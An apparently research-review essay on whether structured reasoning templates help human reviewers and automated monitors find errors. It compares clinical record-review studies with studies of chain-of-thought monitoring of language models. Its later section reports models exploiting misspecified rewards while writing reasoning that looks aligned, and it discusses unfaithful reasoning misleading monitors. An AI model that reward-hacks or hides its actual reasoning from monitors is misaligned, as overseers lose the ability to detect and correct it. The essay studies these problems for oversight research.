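In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) compared several instructions similar to what a template might require. They gave Qwen3-235B two-option multiple-choice questions with added hints, such as a professor's opinion. A monitor read the model's reasoning and predicted what the model would have answered without the hint. The score was the square root of the one Guan and colleagues used, so a monitor that flagged everything would still get zero.

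One instruction asked for "an exhaustive account of your reasoning". Another told the model to begin with general principles for that type of problem and then apply them. A third quoted a definition of faithfulness and warned against omitting anything that had affected the answer. The last described the test, in which a reader would try to predict the model's answers to altered versions of the question, possibly with hints added or removed.

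Describing the test worked best and raised the monitor's score by 11.1 points. The exhaustive and principles-first instructions did less well. Training the model to write reasoning that helped the monitor raised the score by 35.9 points.

The best instruction was also the only one to mention hints. This might explain its advantage, and it suggests that a field such as "hints or opinions in the prompt, and whether they changed the answer" could do better than a general demand for completeness. One of Hase and Potts' training experiments also suggests that the reasoning needs to address the right influence. They put the hint only in the altered question, so the model had to discuss in advance a hint it had not seen. It guessed which kind of hint to discuss, and its reasoning didn't help when it guessed wrong. A developer who doesn't know what might sway a model will have a similar problem choosing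 the fields.

Hase and Potts couldn't test the four instructions on gpt-oss-120b because its reasoning style hardly responds to them. They varied its reasoning effort instead, but asking the model to think for longer barely changed the monitor's score.

A field that asks for a reason can also fail to get a specific one. *Monitorability Disposition* (2026) reports that models required to state a reason gave the same stock reason in every case.

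### Text that predicts behaviour without explaining it

Unfaithful reasoning can still be useful to a monitor. Guan and colleagues hold that a monitor needs only a reliable sign of the behaviour in question, and their view applies to templates too. Barez and colleagues, who are among the strongest critics of treating chains of thought as explanations, accept this view for monitoring.

They also discuss a medical version of the argument. A model might reach the right diagnosis because a case resembles one from its training, then justify the diagnosis with textbook knowledge. The doctor can check the justification against the patient and the textbook, and may have good reason to accept it. But a similar resemblance could mislead the model about the next patient, and the justification would not have warned the doctor of this. An unfaithful explanation can support a particular answer without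 showing when the model is likely to fail.

Monitoring can fail even when a task requires written reasoning, because the model may not need to write down the information that would expose it in order to do the task.

A template helps in this weaker sense only if its entries change when the model's behaviour changes. If the same reason appears in every case, a reader can't use it to tell whether the model followed a hint or ignored it.

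Hase and Potts check for this by running a second monitor that sees the question and the model's answer but none of its reasoning. They count the reasoning as actively harmful where it turns a correct prediction into a wrong one. A developer could do the same with completed templates. In the generator case, a monitor that saw only the manager's remark and the recommendation might well flag the remark as a likely cause of the recommendation. The completed template would give the same monitor a plausible-looking reason not to.

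## How well clinicians find errors in templated records

Measuring how well someone reviews real records is hard because nobody knows how many errors the records contain. Researchers therefore build a realistic record, insert a known number of errors and calculate the detection rate, the share of those errors that a reviewer reports. Reviewers who suspect a test may read more carefully than usual. Reviewers who object to everything also get a high detection rate, so researchers need to count false alarms too.

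### Planted problems in intensive-care charts

A team at Oregon Health & Science University built fictional intensive-care patients in a replica of the hospital's record system. *Participation in EHR based simulation improves recognition of patient safety issues* (Stephenson, Gorsuch and colleagues, 2014) reports a study that used two of these patients, each with 14 safety issues. These included an antibiotic dose that didn't suit the patient's kidney function, a fall in blood pressure, and sedation so deep that the patient barely responded. Trainee doctors read a short summary, spent ten minutes with the chart, then presented the patient and proposed treatment changes.

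The 116 trainees found an average of 39.5% of the issues in one chart and 39.4% in the other. Interns found 30%, residents 42% and fellows, the most experienced group, 49%. For 85% of the issues, the share of trainees who found them was between 20% and 80%, so different people missed different things.

In a pilot with 38 trainees, the researchers also accidentally entered a wrong blood test result. It should have shown 20% band cells, immature white cells that suggest infection, but it showed 20% basophils, a type of white cell that normally makes up about 1%. Only one of 14 trainees noticed. The figure was in a labelled field on the laboratory screen, where a doctor would look for it, so a predictable location was not enough to make a strange value stand out.

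Trainees in the pilot who opened more screens found more issues. Those who used a summary page, which graphed vital signs alongside drugs and test results, found fewer. The page may have given them false confidence, or weaker reviewers may have been more likely to rely on it.

After each session, a researcher showed the trainee what they had missed and where to find it. Twenty-five trainees came back at least a week later to review the other patient, and the average share of problems they found rose from 39.9% to 63.4%, so they still missed more than a third. Among repeat participants, 48% recognized the wrong antibiotic dose, compared with 21% of first-time participants. Stephenson and colleagues credit the training and point out that repeat participants did better than even the first-time fellows. But some of the gain may have come from trainees knowing to expect problems, and the study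 had no comparison group that returned without a debriefing.

Extra reviewers help somewhat. In *Safety issues may be missed in EHR reviews*, Sakata and colleagues at the same university tested 74 staff from several professions as they prepared for intensive-care rounds, and every profession recognised the safety issues poorly. *Use of a novel electronic health record* tested whole teams and found that members of other professions caught some of what the doctors missed, but the teams still had significant blind spots. Of the 145 different orders the teams placed across two cases, only 2% were placed by every team, and 43% were each placed by only one team.

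The Oregon studies scored the issues that people found, so trainees weren't penalized for raising needless concerns. The studies show how well clinicians review a record made up largely of fixed fields and imported data. Because they didn't compare templates, they don't show whether the same clinicians would have found more in another format.

### Errors in drafted replies to patients

In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, Biro and colleagues (2025) had 20 practising primary care doctors review 18 AI-drafted replies to patients in a simulation. Four of the drafts contained planted errors. On average, the doctors missed about two-thirds of the errors. They sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited.

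This detection rate is close to the Oregon one, but probably by coincidence, since each team chose how difficult to make its errors. The tasks also differed. Oregon trainees had to work out what was wrong with a patient's care, whereas doctors with a drafted reply could finish by approving it. The doctors' task is more like reviewing a model's completed template. But the replies were ordinary prose and the study did not compare formats, so it can't show whether headings or fields would have prompted more corrections.

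### What doctors read in a note

Doctors read some parts of a note more closely than others. In *What Do Physicians Read (and Ignore) in Electronic Progress Notes?*, Brown, Marquard and colleagues (2014) tracked the eyes of ten hospital doctors as they read three notes. The doctors then described each patient as if handing over to a colleague. They spent the most time on the impression and plan (also called the assessment and plan) and read it slowly. They read the medication lists, vital signs and laboratory results very quickly, even when those sections were longer. Only 9% of what they said in the handover came from outside the impression and plan.

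Reading the assessment and plan closely and skimming the rest is a sensible way to learn what a colleague thinks, but a poor way to check whether the colleague is right, because the evidence is in the skimmed sections. In the intensive-care notes that Grattan and colleagues studied, most of the errors in copied text were in the assessment and plan, but a reader could recognise many of them only by comparing the plan with current orders and results. A reviewer who read the invented generator form in the same way would study the recommendation and skim the line with the wrong fuel figure.

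Eye tracking is a limited measure of careful review. *Sex Differences in Electronic Health Record Navigation Strategies* recorded doctors' eye movements as they gathered information from a simulated chart before rounds, and no measure of gaze predicted how well they did. Someone can look at a number for a long time without noticing that it is wrong, or read a familiar table at a glance.

### Whether a fixed layout helps the reader

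Some studies vary the record's format, but they mostly measure how quickly and accurately people find information it contains. No one appears to have planted the same errors in templated and free-text versions of a record and compared how many errors reviewers found in each.

The evidence on speed is fairly encouraging. In *Challenges and Opportunities to Improve the Clinician Experience Reviewing Electronic Progress Notes* (2019), 23 residents each reviewed nine notes for each of four patients. The researchers arranged the sections in the traditional order (subjective, objective, assessment, plan), with the assessment and plan first, with the assessment between the subjective and objective sections, or in a mixture that changed from note to note. Residents read fastest when the assessment and plan came first. They took about a minute longer per patient with the traditional order and 1.9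 minutes longer with the mixture. Scrolling averaged 4.2 minutes per patient, about 39% of the reading time.

A consistent order therefore seems to save time, as does putting the judgement first. The residents still rated the traditional order as the least demanding, perhaps because they were used to it. The researchers timed the residents' spoken summaries of each patient but did not score them for accuracy, so faster readers may have missed more.

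*Dynamic Electronic Health Record Note Prototype* (Belden, Koopman and colleagues, 2017) measured how quickly and accurately sixteen primary care doctors could find diagnoses, drug changes and abnormal findings in four notes. The doctors worked under time limits and with an interruption typical of a clinic. One note used the traditional order, and the other three put the assessment and plan first. Two of those three also had collapsible sections that hid the normal findings and listed the abnormal ones in the heading.

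| Layout | Median time to find abnormal symptoms | Median time to find abnormal examination results | Odds of finding an item, relative to traditional order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional order | 20.0 seconds | 23.0 seconds | 1 |
| Assessment first, two columns | 18.7 seconds | 22.0 seconds | 1.66 |
| Assessment first, collapsible | 13.4 seconds | 12.2 seconds | 1.73 |
| Assessment first, two columns, collapsible | 12.9 seconds | 12.6 seconds | 1.37 (not significant) |

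Putting the assessment first had little effect on speed in these two tasks, but collapsing the sections had a large effect. Belden and colleagues also cite a 2013 study in which doctors thought assessment-first notes were faster to use, but timing showed no difference. Accuracy improved in two of the new layouts. The comparison leaves out the examination section because the researchers found a mistake in that part of one note after the doctors had used it. Three of the researchers had reviewed the notes beforehand.

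The collapsible layout lists abnormal findings in the heading so that readers can leave the rest closed. This works as long as the writer recorded everything correctly. If the writer entered a normal lung examination that never took place, it won't appear in the heading, and readers will see the false entry only if they open the section.

Results for radiology reports are mixed. *Free Text Versus Structured Format* randomly assigned 16 senior medical students to read reports in prose or in a structured layout and asked them ten questions about each of 12 cases. The two groups did not differ significantly in accuracy, speed or correct answers per minute. A similar test of 20 radiologists and internists found no significant effect of format on reading time or comprehension. But in an Irish online survey, nearly 150 clinicians remembered the findings and diagnosis better after reading structured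 reports, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Clinicians glean more from structured radiology reports*.

Both results may be right, because the Irish survey tested memory, while the students could presumably consult the report as they answered. A layout could help people remember the main points without helping them look up a detail. Neither study tested whether readers notice that a detail is false, since they only had to learn what the report said.

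### What review removes and what it leaves

Researchers can also use dictated notes to measure how well doctors review their records, because a recording shows what the doctor said. Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*, followed 217 notes from two US health systems. Software transcribed each dictation, a professional transcriptionist corrected the text, and the doctor reviewed and signed it. The researchers made their own careful transcript of every recording and compared all three versions with it. They counted an error as clinically significant if it could plausibly change how someone interpreted the note and so affect the patient's care.

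| Version of the note | Errors per 100 words | Clinically significant errors | Notes with at least one clinically significant error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software transcript | 7.4 | 468 | 63.6% |
| After the transcriptionist | 0.4 | 41 | 14.7% |
| Signed by the doctor | 0.3 | 21 | 7.8% |

Review worked here, mostly because of the transcriptionists, who cut the number of clinically significant errors by 91%. The doctors then cut the remainder by about half. Their smaller reduction doesn't show that they were worse at the job, because the transcriptionists had already dealt with the easier errors and normally listen to the recording as they work. The doctors had to rely largely on memory and the patient's record, and the median note waited almost a day for a signature.

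The error counts are probably too low. Two annotators independently marked a sample of notes, and each missed about 22% of the errors the other found. Their only task was to find errors, and they had a correct transcript to compare against.

The error a reviewer has to catch is often a single word. In *Revealing the most common reporting errors through data mining*, Vosshenrich, Nesic and colleagues (2020) tracked the changes that proofreaders made to 78,625 radiology reports at a Swiss hospital. Proofreaders changed an average of 4.1 words per report, ranging from 0.2 for X-rays to 6.7 for MRI scans. The words that changed most often were "right", "left", "one" and "none", any of which can reverse the meaning of a sentence that otherwise reads normally. The data don't include errors that the proofreaders missed.

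Ambient AI scribes make the reviewer's job harder. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of 57 studies, cites the fall from 63.6% to 7.8% as evidence that human review makes a meaningful difference. That is fair for transcription, where the doctor has already chosen what the note should contain. An ambient scribe selects the content itself, so the reviewer must judge what it left out as well as whether it recorded the words correctly. When different scribes processed the same consultation, only 35.8% of the statements in their notes were consistent.

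According to the same review, 1.47% of the sentences in scribes' notes contained invented content, and scribes omitted clinically relevant content from 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts. Evaluators judged that 44% of the invented sentences and 16.7% of the omissions could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them.

### Why omissions are harder to see

In one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, a doctor dictated an order for 5 mg of oxycodone, an opioid painkiller, every four hours as needed for pain. The software dropped "as needed", and neither the transcriptionist nor the doctor who signed the note restored it. The remaining sentence is grammatical and describes a plausible prescription, but it now means that the drug should be given every four hours whether or not the patient is in pain.

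A reader can check a false statement against the chart or their own knowledge, but to notice an omission they have to think of the missing item unprompted. O'Kane and colleagues make the same point about AI drafts, drawing on simulation studies. Zhou and colleagues' figures fit this, though the difference is modest. Deleted words made up 34.7% of errors in the software transcripts and 40.5% in the signed notes. The signed notes had 4.7% as many deletions as the transcripts and 3.7% as many other errors.

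The Oregon pilot included omissions in the patient's care as well as in the text. Standard practice is to wake a sedated patient each day to reassess the sedation, but nobody had been doing this. Only 16% of trainees noticed the sedation problem, the lowest rate for any issue, while 68% noticed the poor blood sugar control. An abnormal sugar reading appears on the screen as a number, whereas a skipped step leaves a reviewer much less to see.

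A template can prompt readers to notice missing information that they would otherwise overlook, as the empty line for tumour perforation did in the Bern pathologists' report. A separate field for when to give the drug could have done the same for the oxycodone order if it had started empty. If the field had been pre-filled with "every four hours", the reader would have seen a completed line and had even less reason to ask about the timing.

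Hawkins and colleagues (2012) tested pre-filled text in *Prepopulated Radiology Report Templates*. For one week, the department's software opened each report with standard text for that type of scan, and the following week the researchers switched this off. They checked 1,173 of the 12,387 reports for 11 types of error and found no difference in the number of errors per report. Dictation took about as long in both weeks. The systematic review *Structured reporting in radiology* summarises the study as finding that pre-filled text alone affected neither errors nor dictation time.

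Hawkins, Hall and colleagues (2014) then evaluated more carefully designed templates in *Creation and Implementation of Department-Wide Structured Reports*, comparing 644 reports written with them to a sample from their earlier study. Two radiologists checked the text of each new report against the recording of the dictation. The share of reports with an error other than grammar fell from 33% to 26%. The share with an omission that changed the meaning of a phrase or sentence fell from 3.5% to 1.2%. The share in which the radiologist had left in a standard statement that contradicted the dictated findings fell from 3.9% to 0.8%.

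These results compare two kinds of template. AuntMinnie's *Structured radiology reports reduce error rate* describes the earlier sample as 311 reports from when the department already had standard templates but radiologists still had to dictate the content. The new set had 228 templates, which could include menus and fields as well as dictated prose. The fall in contradictory statements suggests that good design can reduce the damage from default text. But the fall was from about 12 reports to about five, and other things in the department may have changed between the two samples.

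The checkers could also find only the defaults that contradicted something the radiologist had said. If a template opens with "The liver is normal" and the radiologist never looks at the liver, nothing in the recording contradicts the default, and a checker would have to look at the scan to catch an error. Both studies counted errors in finished reports, so they measured what radiologists failed to correct in their own work, not how many errors a separate reviewer would have caught.

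### A format that makes the reader respond

The strongest result in favour of structured communication comes from a programme that gave the reader a task. Starmer and colleagues (*Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program*, 2014) studied nine hospitals where paediatric residents learned to hand over patients between shifts using a format called I-PASS. The outgoing doctor states how ill the patient is, summarises the case, lists the actions the next shift must take, and explains what might go wrong and how to respond. The incoming doctor then restates the main points and asks questions, a step called "synthesis by receiver".

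The study covered 10,740 admissions. Medical errors fell 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable injuries from medical care fell from 4.7 to 3.3 per 100. Injuries that were not preventable stayed about the same, which makes it less likely that the improvement came from hospitals treating healthier patients after the change. Handovers took roughly two and a half minutes per patient both before and after.

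The hospitals introduced the format together with workshops, role-playing, an online course, training for senior doctors, observation with feedback and a publicity campaign. No hospital tried the format or the training alone, so the study can't show how much each contributed. It compared each hospital with its own past, and errors fell significantly at only six of the nine. Starmer and colleagues counted errors in patients' care, not how many errors the incoming doctors noticed in what they heard or read.

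Restating the case is still a plausible reason for some of the improvement. A doctor can sign a note after skimming it, as many of Biro and colleagues' participants apparently did with the drafted replies, but it is hard to restate a plan without taking it in. If the incoming doctor repeats the oxycodone order without "as needed", the outgoing doctor can correct it. Restating gives much less protection against a mistake that the outgoing doctor believes. If that doctor has the wrong dose in mind, the incoming doctor may repeat it accurately, and both will think the handover went well.

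## How well people and automated monitors find errors in structured model reasoning

In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) had GPT-5 solve the same problems in six formats, planted one error in some of the written solutions, and asked 50 people recruited from university classes to find it. No one appears to have run a similar test with clinicians, planting the same errors in templated and free-text records.

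### Six formats with planted errors

The plain format came from telling the model to think step by step. In Plan-and-Solve, the model extracts the relevant quantities, makes a plan and then carries it out. Least-to-Most splits the problem into smaller questions and answers them in order. Buffer of Thoughts retrieves a general outline for the type of problem from a library and applies it. For a question about diluting a sugar solution, the outline might give definitions, formulas and a strategy. The other two formats were a direct answer and a majority vote over several attempts.

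Buffer of Thoughts and Plan-and-Solve come closest to a reasoning template, but unlike Ugare and Chandra's certificate, neither has a field for assumptions or requires evidence for each claim.

The problems covered school maths, logic and factual questions that require combining several passages. Each planted error was a wrong calculation or a false premise. In the error-finding task, each person judged one problem in all six formats, and about half of the traces they saw were flawed.

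| Format | False-alarm rate | Localisation accuracy as published | Right step, as a share of all flawed traces | Preferred overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 12.5% (3 of 24) | 60.0% (15 of 25) | 58% | 6% |
| Plain step-by-step | 7.7% (2 of 26) | 95.5% (21 of 22) | 88% | 22% |
| Majority vote | 12.5% (13 of 104) | 73.2% (30 of 41) | 65% | 0% |
| Plan-and-Solve | 19.2% (5 of 26) | 57.1% (12 of 21) | 50% | 26% |
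| Least-to-Most | 20.8% (5 of 24) | 90.5% (19 of 21) | 73% | 22% |
| Buffer of Thoughts | 17.4% (4 of 23) | 52.2% (12 of 23) | 44% | 14% |

The published localisation figures include only readers who named a step. The figures in the next column, calculated from the raw counts, also include readers who missed the error or couldn't say which step it was in.

Readers noticed that something was wrong in 92% to 96% of flawed traces, whatever the format. They found the faulty step most often, and objected to sound reasoning least often, when the trace was in the plain format.

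Lim and colleagues emphasise that people preferred formats that served them worse, but Plan-and-Solve led the plain format by only 13 votes to 11. Least-to-Most is a better example, because it had the highest false-alarm rate even though readers most often chose it as the format that made errors easiest to locate and best helped them evaluate a solution critically. Readers were partly right about it, since it ranked second for locating errors.

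### What a reviewer would get from 1,000 traces

Errors are usually rarer than in this experiment, so false alarms make up a larger share of the traces a reviewer flags. Suppose a reviewer reads 1,000 traces, of which 50 are flawed, and performs as Lim and colleagues' readers did.

| Outcome | Plain step-by-step | Plan-and-Solve |
|---|---|---|
| Sound traces flagged, out of 950 | 73 | 183 |
| Flawed traces flagged, out of 50 | 46 | 48 |
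| Flawed traces flagged at the right step | 44 | 25 |
| Share of all flags that are correct and well placed | 37% | 11% |

A reviewer who checked every flag would find a real error at the marked step a little more than one time in three with the plain format, and about one time in nine with Plan-and-Solve. Almost all the wasted checks would be on sound traces, because they outnumber flawed ones 19 to 1.

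The false-alarm rates behind this calculation are very uncertain, because two people raised false alarms in one format and five in the other. If the formats were equally prone to false alarms, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 40% of the time. Using the combined false-alarm rate of 13.5% for both formats changes the final figures to 25% and 14%. The localisation gap is much harder to explain by chance, so the plain format probably did help these readers locate errors, but the size of its advantage is unclear.

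### Weaknesses in the comparison

Each format came from a different prompt, so the traces differed in wording, length and detail as well as layout. An error in Plan-and-Solve might appear in the plan and again when the model carries it out, and a reader who marked the second appearance would count as wrong. This could partly explain why readers located errors poorly in this format, although the paper doesn't test this. None of the 12 readers who found the right step in Plan-and-Solve chose the right type of error from the list, compared with 10 of 21 for the plain format.

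For the factual questions, the researchers planted errors only in Least-to-Most and Buffer of Thoughts, because the other formats didn't allow a clean edit. Only those two formats' totals therefore include factual questions. The error-finding task used only nine problems in all.

The traces were also short, averaging fewer than four steps. A template might be more useful in a trace of 100 steps, where the reader has to search for the relevant passage. The researchers kept only the 27 of 140 candidate problems that GPT-5 solved correctly in every format. Reading six versions of one problem may have made errors easier to notice, because a reader who had worked out the answer from one version could use it to check the others.

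### Changing the display instead of the reasoning

In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem of different prompts by showing the same solutions to school maths problems in four layouts. The first was plain text, the second showed the text one step at a time with matching colours for each quantity, the third turned the steps into simplified program code, and the fourth drew them as a graph. The last three were interactive and kept the question and a summary of its numbers on screen. The researchers randomly assigned 125 undergraduates to one layout each.

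| Layout | Correctly judged sound or flawed | Error placed at the right step | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Highlighted steps | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Program code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

Structure clearly helped here, and the layout closest to the original prose already showed much of the improvement. But the interactive layouts combined several aids, so the summary or the colours may have mattered more than the division into steps. The differences in time were not significant.

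The study included too few sound solutions to settle the question of false alarms. Each student saw only one, so each layout had only about 30 chances to produce a false alarm. Nine of every ten solutions were flawed, so a student who marked everything as wrong would have scored 90%, more than any group achieved. The paper also gives the same test statistic for accuracy, localisation and time, which looks like a copying mistake, although separate comparisons with plain text support the localisation gains.

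These results are compatible with Lim and colleagues' findings. In one study the model wrote differently for each format, and in the other a second stage rearranged what the model had already written. An orderly display might help readers even if forcing the model to write in that order makes errors harder to locate.

### When free reasoning is too long to read

The case for some kind of structure is stronger for long traces. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), Chen, Sritharan and colleagues surveyed nine experienced users of reasoning models, who worked through a flawed trace and described their difficulties. Several found the trace too long, repetitive and hard to summarise. Four said they couldn't connect conclusions to premises when the model corrected itself or changed direction. Participants also read selectively. One checked the initial plan, another looked for key assumptions, and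 a third took repetition as a sign that the model was struggling.

Chen and colleagues then built ReasonDiag, which leaves the trace unchanged and adds a map of it. The software splits the text into sentences, labels each one's role and links conclusions to their premises. It checks factual claims against web searches and translates logical steps into formulas that a program can test. Readers see suspected errors in red and can follow their effects through the trace.

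On 13 traces that people had labelled sentence by sentence, ReasonDiag found 80% of the errors, but only 31% of its flags were correct. GPT-5 with a simple prompt found 66%, and 43% of its flags were correct. Chen and colleagues deliberately favoured finding more errors, reasonably arguing that dismissing a false flag takes less effort than searching the whole trace. This argument holds only if the reader can recognise a false flag, which is harder in an unfamiliar subject.

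Sixteen people tried the tool ReasonDiag on two traces and rated it 6.25 out of 7 on average for locating errors. One of them, a mathematics student, followed the links back from the answer in a 97-step trace and found that the model had written that it would borrow one from the thousands digit but never reduced that digit. The paper says that the tool helps more than plain text, but the study doesn't establish that it improves diagnosis, because no group worked from plain text and the study measured users' opinions instead of how many errors they found.

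Another participant noticed that the model wrote "but I'm not sure" when it recalled a baseball statistic. The model later used the statistic as an established fact. If a template had required the model to put the statistic in a field labelled "evidence", the model might have left out the doubt.

### Automated monitors and numbered steps

Automated monitors can check long traces without fatigue, but they also struggle to find errors in a fixed format. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* collected 237 solutions to 79 very hard physics questions from three leading models. The prompt required numbered steps, one logical operation per step, and explicit constants, units and conversions. The solutions contained only errors the models had made themselves. Physicists labelled most of the solutions, and Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 separately labelled all 237, although GPT-5.5 had written a third of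 them. The lead author settled disagreements. By the final labels, 107 solutions contained errors, and 24 of those still reached the right answer.

Eight models then monitored the traces without seeing the correct answers. On average, they flagged 62% of the flawed traces and 34% of the sound ones, and they identified the first false step in only 26% of the flawed traces. If one trace in 20 were flawed, fewer than 4% of an average monitor's flags would correctly identify the first false step in a flawed trace.

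The eight monitors varied widely around this average. Claude Fable 5 flagged 73% of flawed traces and about 4% of sound ones, so if the same share of traces were flawed, about half its flags would be correct. DeepSeek V4 Flash flagged nearly everything. All eight read the same numbered format, so the monitor's ability clearly made a large difference. The numbering may still have helped, since the study didn't include free-form solutions for comparison.

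The localisation figure also depends partly on how the faulty step is defined. When both sets of labels marked a step as faulty, they marked the same step only 51% of the time. On the 19 traces where both sets matched the final label, the monitors found the faulty step 38% of the time.

Giving the monitors the correct answer raised the share of flawed traces they flagged to 84%, but the gain came from traces with wrong answers. Detection showed no sign of improvement on the 24 traces that combined a right answer with an error. Most of those errors were fairly harmless because the model had repaired them, they concerned side remarks, or they didn't affect the result. Only two undermined the argument for the answer.

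The researchers also gave seven of the monitors wrong answers labelled "known correct". When the wrong answer was the one a flawed trace had reached, the share of flawed traces flagged was 66 percentage points lower than when monitors had the true answer, and far lower than when they had no answer. In 177 cases, a monitor had earlier found the exact faulty step unaided, but it passed the trace in 55% of those cases after receiving the wrong answer. When the wrong answer contradicted a sound trace, monitors flagged many more sound traces and usually identified a particular step in the middle as the error.

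A template's "check" field could have a similar effect if the model writes there that it has verified the answer. Nobody tested this, and the monitors had more reason to trust an answer in their own instructions than a claim by the model under review. An easy test would be to delete the field and see whether the monitor's verdict changes.

### Giving the monitor a list of errors

A monitor can also follow a template. In *Beyond Content Safety*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that reads a trace as the model writes it and judges each new step in light of the earlier ones. Its prompt lists nine types of error. For each step, the monitor fills in five fields: whether there is an error, the error's type, the monitor's confidence, a quotation of the faulty text and an explanation. The prompt instructs the monitor to flag only statements that the model presents as conclusions,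 not guesses or questions.

The researchers tested it on 450 flawed traces, some with natural mistakes and others from attacks designed to mislead the model or trap it in endless reasoning. Gemini 3 Flash, acting as the monitor, found the first faulty step in 87% of them. This fell to 63% when the researchers removed the list and the request for a type.

| Type of error | With the list | Without the list |
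|---|---|---|
| Misreading the question | 94% | 92% |
| Leaving out a condition | 42% | 40% |
| Representing a quantity or idea wrongly | 76% | 78% |
| Faulty logic | 100% | 96% |
| Wrong calculation | 92% | 92% |
| Contradiction | 96% | 94% |
| Repeating the same reasoning | 94% | 2% |
| Drifting from the question | 98% | 30% |
| Concluding too early | 92% | 44% |

For this model, nearly all the benefit came from the last three types, probably because the monitor could already recognise a wrong calculation but didn't count repetition as an error until the prompt listed it as one. This suggests that defining which behaviours count as problems is a fairly easy way to improve monitoring, and it doesn't require imposing any format on the model being monitored. Even with the list, the monitor still caught fewer than half of the cases where the model had dropped a condition from the question.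 Human readers also tend to miss omissions.

The monitor raised false alarms on two of 193 sound solutions to maths problems (1.04%), both with and without the list. That is far better than the average on the physics questions, but the maths tasks were easier and the attacks often left obvious signs, such as a model repeating "wait, but hold on". In the physics study, showing monitors one step at a time lowered exact localisation from 26% to 20%. The monitors could no longer see later steps in the argument, and each extra step was another chance for a false alarm.

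Automated monitors tend to raise false alarms too. *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that monitors often classified harmless reasoning as problematic, and proposed having the monitor give a structured judgement with supporting evidence.

Wang and colleagues found one failure that a minimal template could prevent. Their software split the reasoning into steps at blank lines. When a model got stuck in a loop without producing a blank line, the software waited for the whole loop and sent it to the monitor as a single step. The monitor detected the loop but ran out of space while quoting it, and the total time rose from 42 seconds to 50. Clear markers between steps would help, and they constrain the model much less than required fields do.

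### Adding structure after the model has finished

Another option is to let the model reason freely and have a second model organise the result. Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs*, had a model link each step of a maths solution to the earlier steps it depends on. A checker then judged the logic of each step using only those earlier steps, which kept out irrelevant text. This raised the accuracy of error identification by 6 to 16 percentage points. The links also distinguish a step that is wrong in itself from one that follows correctly from an earlier mistake, which helps locate the original error. The models tested, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, are now old, and newer ones may need less help.

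*ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to the long, winding traces of reasoning models. It divides a trace into small pieces and labels each one's role, such as planning, reasoning, an assumption or a reflection on earlier work. Fourteen kinds of link show how the pieces relate, such as whether a step carries out a plan or checks or contradicts an earlier result. In the free version of the generator example, a map of the trace could link the manager's preference to the recommendation and mark the fuel calculation as a later step.

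People can apply the scheme consistently. On 31 traces, pairs of annotators reached agreement scores of 0.89 for the labels and 0.92 for the links, where 1 is perfect agreement. Software was less reliable, especially on links. Lee and colleagues compared models' annotations with the human ones, and the best models scored 0.87 out of 1 for labels but only 0.65 for links. A monitor that relied on the automatic map would therefore have quite a few wrong or missing links.

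The automatic method was used on 1,260 traces, and another model judged whether each reasoning step was correct. In the reasoning models' traces, only 14.4% of erroneous steps led to a wrong final answer. Another 79.6% had no link to the final answer, often because the model had abandoned that approach, and 6.0% fed into an answer that was still correct. A monitor that treats every error as equally serious will spend much of its time on errors unconnected to the answer. The map could help it focus on the errors that the answer depends on, if the links are right.

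The free text also contained useful signs of doubt. Steps that the model later commented on favourably were correct 78% of the time, compared with 66% for steps it expressed uncertainty about and 46% for steps it criticised. A template that asks only for results could remove these comments, which can help reviewers decide which steps to check.

Adding structure after a model has written its reasoning can take many model calls. The ReasoningFlow method makes a separate call to find the links to each piece of text, and one model's competition maths traces averaged 456 pieces. Adding structure afterwards also can't recover anything the model never wrote, such as an assumption that a required field might have prompted it to state.

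A tidy map of the links between reasoning steps does not reveal the model's underlying computation, and neither does a completed template. Lee and colleagues compared their links with an experimental measure of how much blocking one step changed the model's predictions for a later step. The measure matched the links no better than did the assumption that each step depended on the ones nearest to it.

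### Detecting misbehaviour

Most of this evidence concerns mistakes, which a model has no reason to hide. There appears to be no published trial that tests how changing a mandated template affects monitors' ability to detect misbehaviour. The closest trial, *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), varies the model's training rather than its reasoning template.

Results from free-form reasoning suggest that better monitors alone would not be enough. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), monitors mostly failed to notice when models exploited a training reward that did not match the intended behaviour. Replacing GPT-4.1 mini with the more capable GPT-5.6 Luna as the monitor raised two monitorability scores by an average of just 0.09 and 0.12, because the stronger monitor helped only when the reasoning contained the relevant information.

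Monitors caught the reward exploitation in some cases where the reasoning stayed long and included a draft of the final output. A template could require such a draft, so a draft field might help. But some models wrote reasoning that appeared to follow the intended goal and then exploited the reward in the output. Such a model could presumably fill in the draft field with something equally innocent-looking.

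## How templates are enforced and what enforcement changes

A template helps a reviewer only if the model follows it. A developer can ask for the template in the prompt, use software that blocks any text that doesn't fit, or train the model to produce it. Prompting is the least forceful method and often fails. Training is more reliable, but it can weaken the connection between the text and what the model does.

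### Asking for a template in the prompt

*ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested six open reasoning models on 300 questions in maths, science and common sense. Each question came with one instruction about the form of the reasoning: use a particular language, stay under a word limit, end with a set disclaimer, write in JSON (a data format made of labelled fields), use only capitals, or avoid commas. A second test applied the same instructions to the visible answer. On average, the models complied in 57.3% of answers but only 15.6% of reasoning traces. Qwen3-235B had the highest compliance in its answers, at 78.7%, but complied in only 25.0% of its reasoning traces.

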